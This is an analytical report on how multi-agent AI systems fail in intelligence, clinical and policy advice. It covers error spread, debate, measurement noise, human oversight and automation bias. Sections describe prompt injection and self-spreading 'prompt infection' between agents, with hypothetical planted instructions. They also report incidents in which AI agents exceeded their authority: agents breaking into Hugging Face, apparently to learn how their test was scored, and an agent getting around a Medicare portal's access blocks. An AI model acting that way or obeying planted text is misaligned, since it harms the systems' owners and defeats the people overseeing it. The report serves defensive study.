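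The agents in this case ran on different models, but the error still spread. They seem to have given an empty file more weight than what the people in the chat said. A label showing who had created the file, and from what source, might have helped.

Richard and colleagues conclude from earlier research that whether an error grows or fades depends more on how the agents are arranged than on the error itself. In a fixed sequence, as in the warfarin example, later agents have nothing to check the facts they receive against. An orchestrator can catch an error by having two subagents look up the same fact in separate sources, but this does not catch an error in its own plan.

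Debate can work in either direction, and Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, gives a formula for when it helps. Let c be the chance that a round of discussion corrects a wrong answer and s the chance that it spoils a right one. Discussion then improves the agents' average accuracy only if they start below this threshold:

threshold = c / (c + s)

Suppose that a round corrects 30 per cent of wrong answers and makes 10 per cent of right ones wrong. The threshold above which a round lowers accuracy is 0.3 divided by 0.4, or 75 per cent. Agents that start at 60 per cent accuracy rise to 66 per cent after one round. Agents that start at 90 per cent fall to 84 per cent, because they have many right answers to lose and few wrong ones to fix.

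The formula assumes that c and s stay constant however many agents already agree, but conformity bias makes that doubtful. Even so, it may help explain why Microsoft's diagnostic panel improved weak models more than strong ones. It also shows why an outside check helps. If an agent can change its answer only when a database or test result supports the change, s falls towards zero and the threshold rises towards 100 per cent.

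### When communication helps

A group of agents may outperform a single model only because it makes more attempts, as may have happened with Microsoft's combined panels. Five agents that debate for three rounds make 15 model calls, so a fairer comparison is with a vote among several independent answers from one model.

The choice of comparison can reverse a result. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi re-examined nine published studies, including one by Choi and colleagues in which five agents debated. Across 14 combinations of models and tests, the debate produced the right answer 71.5 per cent of the time, compared with 67.0 per cent for a single attempt and 74.7 per cent for a simple vote on the answers the five agents gave before debating. The group did better than a single attempt because it had five answers, and the discussion reduced that advantage.

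Across the nine studies, groups of agents beat a single attempt by one model in 123 comparisons where the group could also be compared with repeated attempts. In 53 of these, the group's lead disappeared when the single model got several attempts. We can't infer from this how often coordination works in general, because six of the nine studies were sceptical audits. One of the more favourable studies, by Wunderlich and colleagues, found a gain of about two percentage points with a comparable amount of computation.

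Sajjadi Mohammadabadi identifies three conditions under which communication can raise accuracy: the agents hold different evidence, they have a reliable outside check, or they run on models that make different mistakes. If all the agents have the same evidence and no outside check, their messages cannot add information about the right answer and can only prompt a model to make better use of what it already has.

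His own experiments gave these conditions limited support. They relied mainly on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, so stronger models may do better. In one experiment, five agents each saw the evidence for a wrong answer but only part of the evidence for the right one. Agents that voted without communicating were right 7.7 per cent of the time, and debate raised this to 18.2 per cent. Random guessing would have scored 25 per cent, and debate did slightly better when he replaced the agents' messages with messages about unrelated questions. All five agents mentioned all their private evidence on only 6 per cent of the questions. A single model call given all the evidence was right 92.5 per cent of the time.

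Combining Llama with a second model made their errors less alike but barely changed the result of a vote. An experiment in which agents wrote computer code with an outside check found a gain of nearly nine points over irrelevant messages, but the sample was too small to rule out chance.

Some results are better. Performance on GPS-Bench improved when agents exchanged evidence that the others lacked. In the abdominal pain study, the best team combined Gemini and GPT-4o and was more accurate than a team built entirely on either model. The teams also labelled blood results more accurately than single agents in 87.5 per cent of comparisons, although teams and single agents were almost level on diagnosis.

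The evidence suggests that if one agent can read everything relevant, giving it everything is usually better than using a group. Coalition partners with separate secrets can't always do that, and neither can hospitals that keep some records apart for privacy. For them, a group may be worth its risks, provided that each agent passes on what only it holds. Debate among agents with identical evidence is much harder to justify. On a set of general knowledge and reasoning questions, five copies of Llama were unanimous and wrong 16.4 per cent of the time after debating, compared with 2.4 per cent for five independent attempts.

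### How much of the gain is noise?

Even a fair comparison can mislead if it is too small, because the same system scores differently each time it runs. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy discovered how large this effect can be while testing whether agents do better when they receive warnings about earlier failures. Their agents, which used Claude Haiku 4.5, attempted 100 simulated customer-service tasks twice. In two versions of the system, warnings from the first attempt were available during the second. On the second attempt, these two versions and a third without warnings each succeeded 54 per cent of the time.

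On the first attempt, one warning system beat the other by 18 percentage points, a statistically significant difference. Yet there were no warnings to share at that stage, so all three versions should have performed alike. When the researchers repeated the experiment, the same system lost by three points. The two most similar versions differed by ten points in the first experiment and not at all in the second. The combined estimate of the difference between them was five points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from -2 to 12.

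Kaliyev and Maryanskyy then compared the 12-point upper limit with ten gains reported for multi-agent designs, and seven of the gains were smaller. The comparison can't support the later claim that most gains from coordination fall below the level of noise. The ten gains come from eight papers with different models, tasks and units of measurement, while the limit comes from one model on one set of tasks. In a smaller trial with airline bookings, the difference between equivalent versions was about zero. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy call their comparison a motivation for better measurement and "not a verdict on the underlying systems". Richard and colleagues repeat the seven-in-ten figure without that warning, which shows that a claim can gain authority among human authors too.

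The estimated noise is smaller in a medical system. *CausalOdyssey* (2026) describes a group of agents that ranks possible rare diseases. Its developers removed, one at a time, agents that run only after the ranking is complete and so cannot affect it. Across 624 patients, the share with the correct disease ranked first still changed by up to 2.4 percentage points, only because the ranking agent ran again. Someone who saw only that change might have concluded that the removed agent had made the ranking worse.

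By this standard, the gap of almost ten points between the Best of Breed team and the best team is too large to dismiss as noise, but the gap of less than two points between the best team and the best single agent could be noise. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy calculate that on their customer-service tasks, reliably detecting a five-point gain would take about 1,000 tasks, even if both systems attempt the same ones, and a ten-point gain would take about 250. A hospital that compared two arrangements on 50 cases could easily miss a gain of 20 points.

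## Manipulated information and agents that exceed their authority

The failures described so far came from agents' own mistakes or from poor coordination. Two further risks have different causes. An outsider may influence a group of agents by planting text in the material they read, such as an enemy's false report, which an agent may repeat without exceeding its permissions. An agent may also take an action that nobody authorised, such as opening files that its owner never meant it to see, even when its sources are entirely reliable.

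### How an agent mistakes text for an instruction

In a prompt injection, someone places text in material an agent reads, and the agent follows it as an instruction. This can happen because a language model receives its instructions and the retrieved material as one stream of text. Software can mark which part came from the user and which from a web page, and developers train models to respect the difference, but this training doesn't always work. An agent that finds "approve this application" in an applicant's letter may therefore do so, whereas a clerk would know that the applicant can't give that order.

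Ordinary disinformation can fool people and software alike. An injected instruction targets the software, and a person who skims the same document may not notice it. Hypothetical cases show how this could affect each of the three settings:

- **Intelligence reports.** In the island garrison example, the enemy publishes a false report that the missile launcher has left, with text telling any software to mark the report as confirmed. The collection agent then describes the strait as clear.
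- **Patient records.** A patient who takes warfarin uploads a leaflet from a company that sells supplements. Text in the leaflet tells software to leave the product out of lists of medicines, so the doctor's note does not mention a possible interaction.
- **Public consultations.** A lobby group's response to the proposed driving charge includes text telling software to treat its view as typical. The minister reads a summary that overstates the opposition.

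People already make injection attempts in public. Reid and colleagues (2026) cite a count of 506 in 72 hours on Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents. The count does not show how many succeeded.

### How the effect spreads and lasts

In a group, an agent that reads planted text may repeat it in a message to another agent. The second agent then receives the text from a fellow agent rather than from an unfamiliar web page, and Reid and colleagues note that agents tend to assume that requests from earlier agents are legitimate. They describe work by Lee and Tiwari on "prompt infection", in which the planted text causes each agent to pass the text on to the agents it deals with. The wording may change as the text spreads, which makes copies harder to recognise.

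The number of routes planted text can take between agents depends on how the agents are connected. Ten agents in a fixed sequence have nine links between them. If all ten can exchange messages with each other, there are 45 links, and the text can bypass a blocked link by passing through another agent. An agent with no internet access can still receive planted text from an agent that is online.

Shared memory can make the effect outlast the original document. If an agent reads the supplement leaflet and saves a note that the patient takes nothing else, deleting the leaflet does not remove the note. To the next agent, the note looks like an ordinary entry in the record. In the AI Village experiment, a shared file sustained a false belief for days, although people kept correcting the agents. Reid and colleagues point out that current tests measure how readily agents switch to a wrong answer,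 but not how hard it is to correct them afterwards.

### Helpful and misleading suggestions in a simulated clinic

An outsider may be able to change a group of agents' advice with a plausible suggestion rather than a planted instruction. *Examining the Vulnerability of Multi-Agent Medical Systems to Human Interventions* (Liu, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a simulated clinic with five agents, all using GPT-4.1. A patient agent described symptoms to a doctor agent, which questioned it for ten turns and could then consult a specialist agent for up to five more. A measurement agent supplied test results, and a priming agent made the suggestions.

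Each suggestion named a medical field and a group of conditions within it, such as dermatology and skin cysts. It was either correct or wrong, and came with or without reasons. The software inserted it when the doctor agent's diagnosis had changed sharply from one turn to the next. The priming agent, which had the correct diagnosis, wrote all the suggestions, and no human made any of them, despite the study's title.

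The table shows how often the doctor agent's final diagnosis was correct. The last three columns come from a separate experiment that limited when the suggestions could appear.

| Suggestion | Main test | With patient only | With specialist only | In both conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Correct | 56% | 60% | 60% | 76% |
| Correct, with reasons | 60% | 64% | 52% | 60% |
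| Wrong | 48% | 32% | 40% | 40% |
| Wrong, with reasons | 48% | 32% | 48% | 36% |

In the main test, wrong suggestions reduced accuracy by two percentage points. That would be a single patient if the test used 50 cases, as a related experiment with the same baseline did. The separate experiment found much more harm, but it used only 25 cases, all with sharp changes of diagnosis in both conversations. Its largest drop, from 60 to 32 per cent, is seven patients. In one column of the results, even correct suggestions with reasons lowered accuracy, so chance probably explains some of the variation.

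Liu and colleagues also claim gains of up to 40 per cent from correct suggestions. The figure seems to be relative to a baseline of only 19 per cent. The system scored above that baseline even when given wrong suggestions, at 29 to 44 per cent, so the baseline is probably a poor measure of how the system performs without suggestions.

After wrong suggestions, the doctor agent also ordered more tests and disagreed with the specialist more often. After correct ones, it sometimes settled on a diagnosis early and skipped the specialist. In one case, a patient who had long taken the antipsychotic haloperidol was confused, feverish and stiff. The priming agent wrongly suggested viral encephalitis. The doctor agent took up the idea at first, then returned to the correct diagnosis, a dangerous reaction to the drug.

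The study gives some evidence that unverified suggestions can mislead a group of agents, but it does not establish how often. The suggestions were worded as opinions, so a filter for hidden commands would probably have missed them.

### What an agent may do and what it can do

An agent's authority is the set of actions it may take on a task, as decided by someone entitled to grant that permission. Its tools often let it do more. For example, a hospital might give its records agent a login that opens every patient's file, while a doctor's request authorises it to read only one. Opening any other patient's file would be unauthorised, even though the login would work.

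An orchestrator can delegate only the authority it holds, and it should usually delegate less. For example, a subagent that checks for drug interactions needs to read the patient's list of medicines but does not need permission to change it.

Delegation creates a problem that a single agent does not have. Suppose the agent writing the doctor's note cannot change prescriptions, but can send messages to a pharmacy agent that can. It asks the pharmacy agent to cancel the antibiotic, and the pharmacy agent complies because the request came through the usual channel. Computer security specialists call this the confused deputy problem. The two risks combine if planted text prompted the request, because an outsider has then used the authority of an agent that never read the text.

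Authority can also change or end while agents are working. Reid and colleagues describe a hypothetical company that authorises a purchasing agent to spend $20,000, then lowers the limit to $10,000 during negotiations. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to pay more than $10,000. Similarly, if someone stops an orchestrator, its subagents may keep running unless the shutdown reaches them too.

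### Two incidents in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated through an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, even though they recognised that it was out of scope and unethical. Many of the agents on the board had mistakenly received impossible tasks, and the attack's main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked. The investigators came from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research and took no payment from OpenAI, but they had only six days on site, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

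In the earlier incident, in June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on government documents, the agent retrieved non-public data and created a small test file on the server. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quoted Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as saying the agent "found a way around those blocks" after the portal refused its requests. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, and Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact relatively minor.

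OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August but did not notify the Australian government until 10 September. At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that Albanese said investigators would also examine why government systems had failed to detect the breach.

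Both incidents are evidence about agents that exceed their authority. The published accounts do not suggest that an outsider planted instructions in either case. The Hugging Face incident is weak evidence of how often an advisory system would do something similar, because the test asked agents to exploit software weaknesses, and a planning or diagnostic system would normally have a different task and fewer tools for an attack. But it does show that an agent can identify an action as out of bounds and still take it, so written instructions are not a sufficient limit. It also shows that an organisation can be wrong about which of its agents can communicate.

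The Medicare case is closer to advisory work, since a ministry might well ask an agent to research medical spending. But the agent was an internal model that lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public products, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reported that OpenAI was evaluating it at the time. OpenAI found the breach in a review of billions of evaluation and training runs. It has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. These figures suggest that such behaviour is rare per run, although OpenAI could count only the cases it detected.

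Richard and colleagues see the failures disclosed in July 2026 as symptoms of a wider problem: much testing of AI systems is ad hoc and lacks a basis in engineering standards. This is a reason to be cautious about test results for military advisory systems too, but not evidence that those systems would break into anything.

### What the defences cost

Reid and colleagues describe many controls that could in principle reduce these risks, but do not claim to have measured how well each works. The main defences also make the agents less useful.

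The simplest safeguard is to give each agent access only to the data and tools its task requires. This may not stop an attack, but it limits the damage a compromised agent can do. However, the restriction also prevents the agent from following an unexpected lead. For example, an agent limited to the main targeting database could not have found the analyst's record of changes at the Minab school.

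Separation of duties means that no agent can both start and complete a consequential action. In one version, an agent with no power to act reads outside material and passes a paraphrase to the agents that can act. This can stop a planted command from reaching them, but the paraphrase may still repeat a false claim or leave out useful details.

Organisations can also restrict agents to trusted sources, but this is impractical for some of the work described here. Public consultations are meant to gather views from strangers, and intelligence agencies need to read what their adversaries publish. In these cases, the software can label each claim with its origin and keep the label as agents pass the claim along. Someone then has to check important claims against an independent source, which uses up some of the time the agents saved. Approving a source once may not be enough, because its contents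 can change. On Moltbook, for example, people could edit existing posts without logging in.

Human approval is most valuable for actions that nobody can undo, such as firing a weapon, giving a drug or sending confidential data to another organisation. Reid and colleagues acknowledge that requiring approval makes a system slower and harder to use at scale. Organisations therefore have to choose which actions need approval, and perhaps use automatic rules to block others. A list that covered only weapons and prescriptions would not have stopped the agent at the Medicare portal, which was supposed to be looking up statistics. A rule that agents must ask a person whenever a system refuses them access might have stopped it, but an expired password would then also stop agents, perhaps overnight.

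## When advice amounts to a decision

An agent can settle an important question while following every rule and staying within its task. If it stops searching after five sources or drops one of six options, the person who reads its report has less left to decide and may not know it.

Official statements leave little room for the possibility that advice amounts to a decision. The Department of War says that Agent Network, which presents commanders with options, keeps them in charge of every decision. MeriTalk quoted Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, as saying that it keeps "human judgment at the center of every targeting decision". Stanley's claim is stronger, because a commander can be in charge, in the sense that no strike happens without their approval, even if most of the judgement behind the strike took place in software.

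*Understanding Command and Control* (Alberts and Hayes, 2006) defines decisions as "choices among alternatives", including choices that people make without noticing. A decision right belongs to the person or organisation that others accept as the authority on a certain kind of choice, whether because of law, role, custom or force of personality. The formal allocation of these rights can differ from the effective allocation, meaning who makes the choices in practice.

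A system advises on a question if the person with the formal right to answer it also makes the effective choice. It decides the question if its output fixes the answer and that person has no realistic chance of changing it. The same report can advise on one question and decide another. A list of three convoy routes lets the commander choose the route, but it may already have settled that the convoy will move tonight.

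### The kill-chain argument

Davidovic (2026) argues in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* that the official distinction does not hold for agents built on language models that analyse intelligence, merge sensor data or manage battles in lethal operations.

1. A sound decision to attack involves more than approving a target. Someone has to judge what to look for, when the evidence is good enough and when to consult someone else.
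2. In a system run by agents, a language model makes those judgements.
3. Written rules do not give the judgements back to people, because the model also interprets the rules.
4. Human judgement has to help explain why the attack happened. Approval at the end does not meet this requirement if agents chose the evidence.

Suppose a commander thinks one of several trucks is carrying a hostage and asks the system which one. The commander may see only the result, but to reach it an agent chooses which cameras to check, judges whether a patch of blue matches the hostage's clothing, and decides how sure it needs to be before it reports. If a radar measures a truck's speed at 45 mph and a camera measures 38, the agent must also judge whether they detected the same truck.

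Older systems require human input at points their developers fixed in advance, whereas an agent can carry on without it. In one of Davidovic's examples, an agent has a record that tree shade once changed the apparent colour of a similar vehicle, so it accepts lower confidence or sends another sensor. Developers can write a rule about when to consult a person, but a model may still have to interpret it. Microsoft's diagnostic panel is a medical parallel, because the panel itself estimates the certainty that has to pass its threshold.

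The last step depends on why people want human judgement. Draft text from international talks on autonomous weapons calls for "context-appropriate human judgment and control", but supporters disagree about its purpose. Some want safer weapons, while others want to trace responsibility to a person or protect human dignity. Davidovic proposes a minimum that any of them could accept: human judgement must be one of the main things we would mention in an ordinary explanation of why an attack happened.

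She compares the commander to a prosecutor who charges an innocent person. A police officer told the prosecutor that someone resembling the suspect was in the area and that the suspect owns the right type of gun, but left out a video that proves an alibi. The prosecutor signed the papers, but the officer's omission is the main explanation for the mistake.

Davidovic acknowledges that it is unclear how far armed forces have got with agents of this kind, so the argument is about a type of design and does not rest on any known strike.

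### Objections and replies

Human staffs already filter what commanders see, yet few people conclude from this that commanders decide nothing. Alberts and Hayes note that traditional armed forces let specialists such as logisticians make choices within the commander's guidance, then issue the orders in the commander's name. The prosecutor example even seems to support this objection, since the police officer who withheld the alibi was human.

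The best reply is that a staff officer's filtering is human judgement. If an intelligence officer decides that two sightings are enough, a person's reasoning still helps explain the attack, and the commander can question that person. *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* (Nichols, 2026) adds that a person ordered into a position becomes answerable, while an agent does not. It is an opinion piece that draws on the dozens of agents Nichols runs at home as a hobby. This reply supports the requirement that some person's judgement should count. It gives less support to the official claim that the *commander* decides, because human staff can also take the decision away from the commander.

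Another objection is that fixed checks can sit outside the model. Richard and colleagues describe software that checks an agent's proposed action against a precise rule when the agent tries to use a tool, and blocks the action if it breaks the rule. Suppose the rule is that no strike option may reach the commander if the target was last seen more than two hours ago. Ordinary software can compare the times without a model interpreting the rule. The claim that a model interprets every rule is therefore too strong, and Davidovic herself recommends adding parts that language models do not interpret.

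Such checks work only for rules that someone can write exactly, such as "less than two hours old", and not for rules like "enough evidence to attack". Richard and colleagues similarly argue that formal proofs suit the outer limits of a system's behaviour better than its mission goals. A check can also depend on information that an agent supplies. If an agent records that a building is empty, the software can confirm that the entry exists, but not that the building is empty.

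The people who design and test the system also exercise judgement. Davidovic accepts that a person need not be involved at every step, but argues that a developer can be so far removed from an outcome that their intentions no longer explain it, especially if agents set their own subgoals and change plans based on stored memories. She does not specify how far that is. Someone who writes a fixed rule seems close enough, since their intentions in setting the two-hour limit help explain why a strike did not go ahead.

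Finally, a commander can ask what the system left out. In the Brazilian design by Braga and colleagues, the chain of evidence behind each recommendation would help an officer find a weak source, but a list of the sources an agent used does not show which ones it ignored. The commander also needs a reason to suspect a gap, and the answer may come from the same system that left it. Asking is more useful if the system records the sources and options it rejected, or if the commander can ask an analyst who works independently of the agents.

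Davidovic argues that agents process too much information for people to monitor in real time, so other agents would have to do the monitoring. The people in charge would then be judging whether the software was working normally, which is a different question from whether the target is lawful.

Davidovic's argument shows that approval alone does not prove human judgement, but it does not establish her broader conclusion that armed forces cannot justifiably use such agents for these tasks under current or foreseeable conditions. That would require showing that people can never set the important limits in advance or reopen questions that agents have settled. She considers a ban unrealistic in any case, and advises governments not to rely on human approval as their main safeguard.

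The argument also applies less clearly to software that does not choose its own evidence, such as a program that ranks routes on a fixed map. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) warn that criticisms of one type of military AI do not always apply to another. But they note that any decision support system can undermine judgement by how it frames options, and such systems have existed since the 1970s.

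### What changes when agents choose the sources

Alberts and Hayes describe command and control along three dimensions: who holds which decision rights, who interacts with whom, and who has what information. Richard and colleagues argue that AI agents change all three at once, often without anyone having decided to change them.

In the naval example, the system that maintains the picture of the surrounding sea looks for gaps in it and chooses which ships, aircraft or allied networks to query. That choice determines what the commander can reason about, so the system gains an effective decision right. If it misses a gap, it won't search there, and the picture may look complete to everyone else.

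Officers who used to compare notes now receive a combined result from the orchestrator, which changes how they interact. The distribution of information also changes because the system's memory passes from one watch to the next. The new officer inherits more information than before, but the system may not separate what a sensor detected from what an agent inferred. If an agent guesses at midnight that a contact is a fishing boat, that guess may be treated as fact by morning.

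Decision rights can also shift in an all-human force. Alberts and Hayes give the example of an ambush, in which junior commanders depart from the plan and inform headquarters afterwards. They suggest that decision rights can be spread widely only if people understand the overall intent and the available options, trust one another and are highly competent. It seems reasonable to require at least as much of an agent before giving it the same freedom. Richard and colleagues point out that when an agent changes priorities, the commander may be unable to tell whether it responded to new intelligence or misread the original intent.

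An organisation can at least allocate these rights deliberately. According to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026), the command's head, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said that staff ask for each task whether an agent should do it alone or a person should check it, and that all the agents' work currently has a human in the loop. This is an official account without published evidence, but the question is a good one and should also be asked about choices within a task, because a person who checks the finished analysis may never learn how the agent chose its sources.

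Approval rates are a poor guide to who is deciding. Richard and colleagues say that a system effectively takes over when people approve almost everything it recommends, but a commander might also approve almost everything an excellent staff recommends. They suggest recording rejections and the reasons for them, which would be better evidence that people still use judgement when they approve recommendations.

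The three hypothetical cases below test the distinction with two questions: what best explains the outcome, and did the person in charge have a realistic chance to change it?

### Three strike options with one assumption

In the island garrison example, the commander asks for ways to destroy the enemy's missile launcher. The system proposes an air strike tonight, a ship-launched missile at dawn or an armed drone tomorrow. The commander spends an hour comparing their timing, cost and danger to the crews, then chooses the missile. All three options rely on an old database entry that lists the warehouse beside the launcher as disused. Nobody has checked the entry, and families are sheltering in the warehouse.

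With the system's advice, the commander made a real choice about which weapon to use, but never got to consider whether to attack beside an occupied building. The old entry explains the deaths better than anything the commander weighed during that hour. A longer list of options would not have helped if every option relied on the same entry.

The options would remain advice if the system showed which assumptions they shared, gave the source and date of each assumption, and offered to check the warehouse first. A fixed rule could also hold back any strike option that lacked a recent sensor report on nearby buildings. If the commander knew the entry was old and attacked anyway, the decision would be the commander's, even if it was a bad one.

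### A diagnosis without the key test

A man arrives at hospital with chest pain. The agents suggest a heart tracing and blood tests, and the results seem to fit a heart attack. The doctor accepts the diagnosis and starts blood thinners. But the man has a tear in the wall of his aorta, the body's main artery. This can resemble a heart attack, and blood thinners can make it more dangerous. No agent suggested a CT scan, which would probably have shown the tear.

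This case is harder because the doctor does not depend entirely on the agents. She can examine the patient, and her training covers aortic tears. If she considered a tear and thought it unlikely, her own judgement helps explain the treatment, and the agents only gave her incomplete advice.

Suppose a doctor relies on the agents' summary, which leaves out the patient's description of a sudden, tearing pain. She then has little reason to ask for a scan, so the agents have effectively decided that the evidence is complete. The same recommendation could be only advice to a doctor who knew about the pain.

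To advise the doctor and leave the decision to them, the AI summary should name any dangerous conditions that nobody has ruled out and the tests that could rule them out. A ranked list is not enough, because a condition may rank low only because nobody has tested for it. The doctor also needs access to the patient's own account and enough time to use it.

### A shortlist without the cheapest policy

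A minister asks for ways to reduce traffic in a city centre. The agents consider a dozen policies and present four, including a driving charge and a new tram line. They leave out the cheapest, retiming the traffic lights. The minister chooses the driving charge.

Every shortlist leaves something out, and whether an omission amounts to a decision depends on whose standard excluded the policy. The agents applied the minister's standard if she asked for a cut in traffic of at least a fifth and good evidence showed that retiming the lights could not achieve it. If she asked for good value and they dropped the policy because few studies mentioned it, they replaced her standard with their own and effectively decided that the city would not try the cheap policy first. A request for "ambitious" options falls between these cases, because the agents have to interpret the word and may treat a cheap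 policy as unambitious.

The minister probably has more chances to discover the omission than the commander or the doctor. Policies often take months to adopt, and officials, the finance ministry or the public may suggest the traffic lights before then. This protection is weaker if the finance ministry uses the same agents and receives the same shortlist.

A list of rejected policies, with a short reason for each, would let the minister reopen the question quickly. A fixed rule could also require every shortlist to include the cheapest policy considered and the option of doing nothing. Neither measure would reveal policies the agents had not considered, so the minister would still need people to suggest others before she chose.

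## What human oversight needs in order to work

Agents can settle a question without anyone noticing, so a person has to be able to reopen it. Human oversight is a person's ability to understand, question, correct or stop a system in time to prevent harm. A signed form does not prove that the signer had this ability. Richard and colleagues warn that oversight "cannot be assumed from the mere presence of an operator".

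### Before, during or after

When a system needs approval before acting, it waits until a person accepts, edits or rejects its proposal. This suits irreversible actions that are rare enough to examine one at a time, such as a missile strike or an emergency operation. But the delay can itself cause harm, for example when a patient is bleeding.

With supervision during action, the system keeps working while a person watches and can interrupt it. This suits continuous work in which damage builds slowly enough for someone to stop it. For example, an officer might supervise agents that reroute supply trucks all day, since a truck on the wrong road can turn round.

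In a retrospective review, a person examines the records of finished work. This suits frequent, small and reversible steps, such as sorting 10,000 consultation responses. It works as oversight only for later cases, because it can't help anyone already harmed by the first error.

One system may need all three. In the warfarin example, the doctor approves the antibiotic before the patient gets it, a pharmacist can halt the agents if they start opening other patients' files, and the hospital audits a sample of the agents' searches each month.

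Missile defence is hard to oversee because an interception is irreversible, but people have no time to approve each shot when hundreds of drones are incoming. They have to make most of the decisions in advance, by setting what the software may fire at and where, and then supervise it with the power to stop it.

### Five conditions

A person who oversees a system needs to understand accurately how it works and where it tends to fail. A doctor who uses one agent for months may learn that it misses drugs that other clinics prescribed. A group's weak points depend on which agents work together, and an orchestrator may later assemble a different set. Richard and colleagues add that people can adjust their reliance on a system only if they know its standard of performance. That standard keeps changing if the agents' memory keeps altering their behaviour.

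The person also needs to know what is happening beyond the screen. The screen may show only what the software has selected, and each round of summarising between agents can remove more information. This selection is the pattern behind the title of Talbert's *The Triage Trap* (2026). A doctor can go and talk to the patient, but a commander usually can't go and look at the strait.

Authority to intervene means having both the right to stop or change an action and a practical way to do so. A lieutenant who has to wake a colonel to reject a target formally has the right but may hesitate to use it. In a group of agents, an order to stop may not reach every subagent. In a coalition, an officer may have no power over an ally's agents.

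The person also needs enough time to notice a problem, understand it and act before the harm occurs. Richard and colleagues note that agents which delegate to one another raise the pace of activity and leave less time between a failure and its consequences. For example, one wrong coordinate could be copied into three plans before the officer has opened the first.

Finally, the amount a person has to check must be manageable. Nobody can read every message among ten agents and still save time by using them, but someone who reads only the final recommendation won't see how the agents reached it. The designer has to choose a few things for a person to check, such as the original source for any fact the recommendation depends on.

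### Six reviewers or two

Suppose a system makes 120 recommendations an hour and a proper check takes three minutes. Checking them all takes 360 minutes, so the organisation needs six reviewers working without breaks. Two reviewers would have only one minute for each recommendation.

If a three-minute review consists of one minute to read the recommendation, one to open its source and one to look for contrary evidence, a reviewer with only one minute can read the recommendation but has no time for the two steps that would reveal an error.

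If the two reviewers insisted on spending three minutes on each recommendation, they would finish 40 an hour while 80 more joined a queue. After an eight-hour shift, 640 would be waiting, which would take the two of them another 16 hours to review.

Even six reviewers may be too few, because work arrives unevenly. If 30 recommendations arrive within five minutes, six reviewers can check only ten of them in that time. At the 1,000 recommendations an hour claimed for Maven, the same check would need 50 reviewers.

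An organisation can hire more reviewers, slow the system down or spend more time on some recommendations than others. Suppose 20 of the 120 recommendations could get someone killed and the rest concern fuel deliveries. Two reviewers could give three minutes to each of the 20 and 36 seconds to each of the others. But this relies on someone sorting them correctly, and a fuel delivery can matter a great deal to a garrison with five days' supply.

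Sources disagree about how little time reviewers get in practice. Early reports said that Israeli operators had only seconds to decide on targets generated by Lavender, a system that searches databases of suspected combatants. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) say those reports are probably wrong. They attribute the way Israel used Lavender to the confidence levels its commanders had chosen to accept.

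### Why reviewers accept wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It leads to two kinds of error. A doctor may overlook a torn aorta because the system raised no alarm, or prescribe the wrong dose because the system recommended it.

Older research on aviation, medicine and the military attributes both errors to how people divide their attention. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which rejects simple laziness as the explanation. It is sensible to watch a reliable machine less closely, but doing so can lead to both errors. Kahn and colleagues cite work by Lyell and Coiera in which people made more of these errors when the automation was constantly very accurate than when its accuracy varied. An improved system makes fewer mistakes, but people may be less likely to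 catch the ones that remain.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) finds mixed evidence on whether time pressure is also a cause, and suggests that its effect depends on the task. Reviewers given three minutes have time for a proper check but may still not do one.

#### Clinicians

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70 per cent of both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

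Physicians given sound recommendations for all six cases scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed recommendations for three of the six scored 73.3 per cent. The adjusted difference across all six cases was 14 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If both groups benefited equally on the three cases where both had sound recommendations, the flawed ones lowered scores on the other three by about 28 points.

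Automation bias may not explain the whole gap. The trial had no group without AI, so some of the physicians given flawed advice may have done worse only because they lacked the help that the others received. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that in a separate simulation with 223 healthcare professionals, incorrect AI advice pushed accuracy significantly below the baseline, so bad advice can be worse than none.

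Experience offers some protection against incorrect AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the rate fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent. The "AI" was simulated and involved no language model, but the study is the clearest evidence here that expertise alone is not enough.

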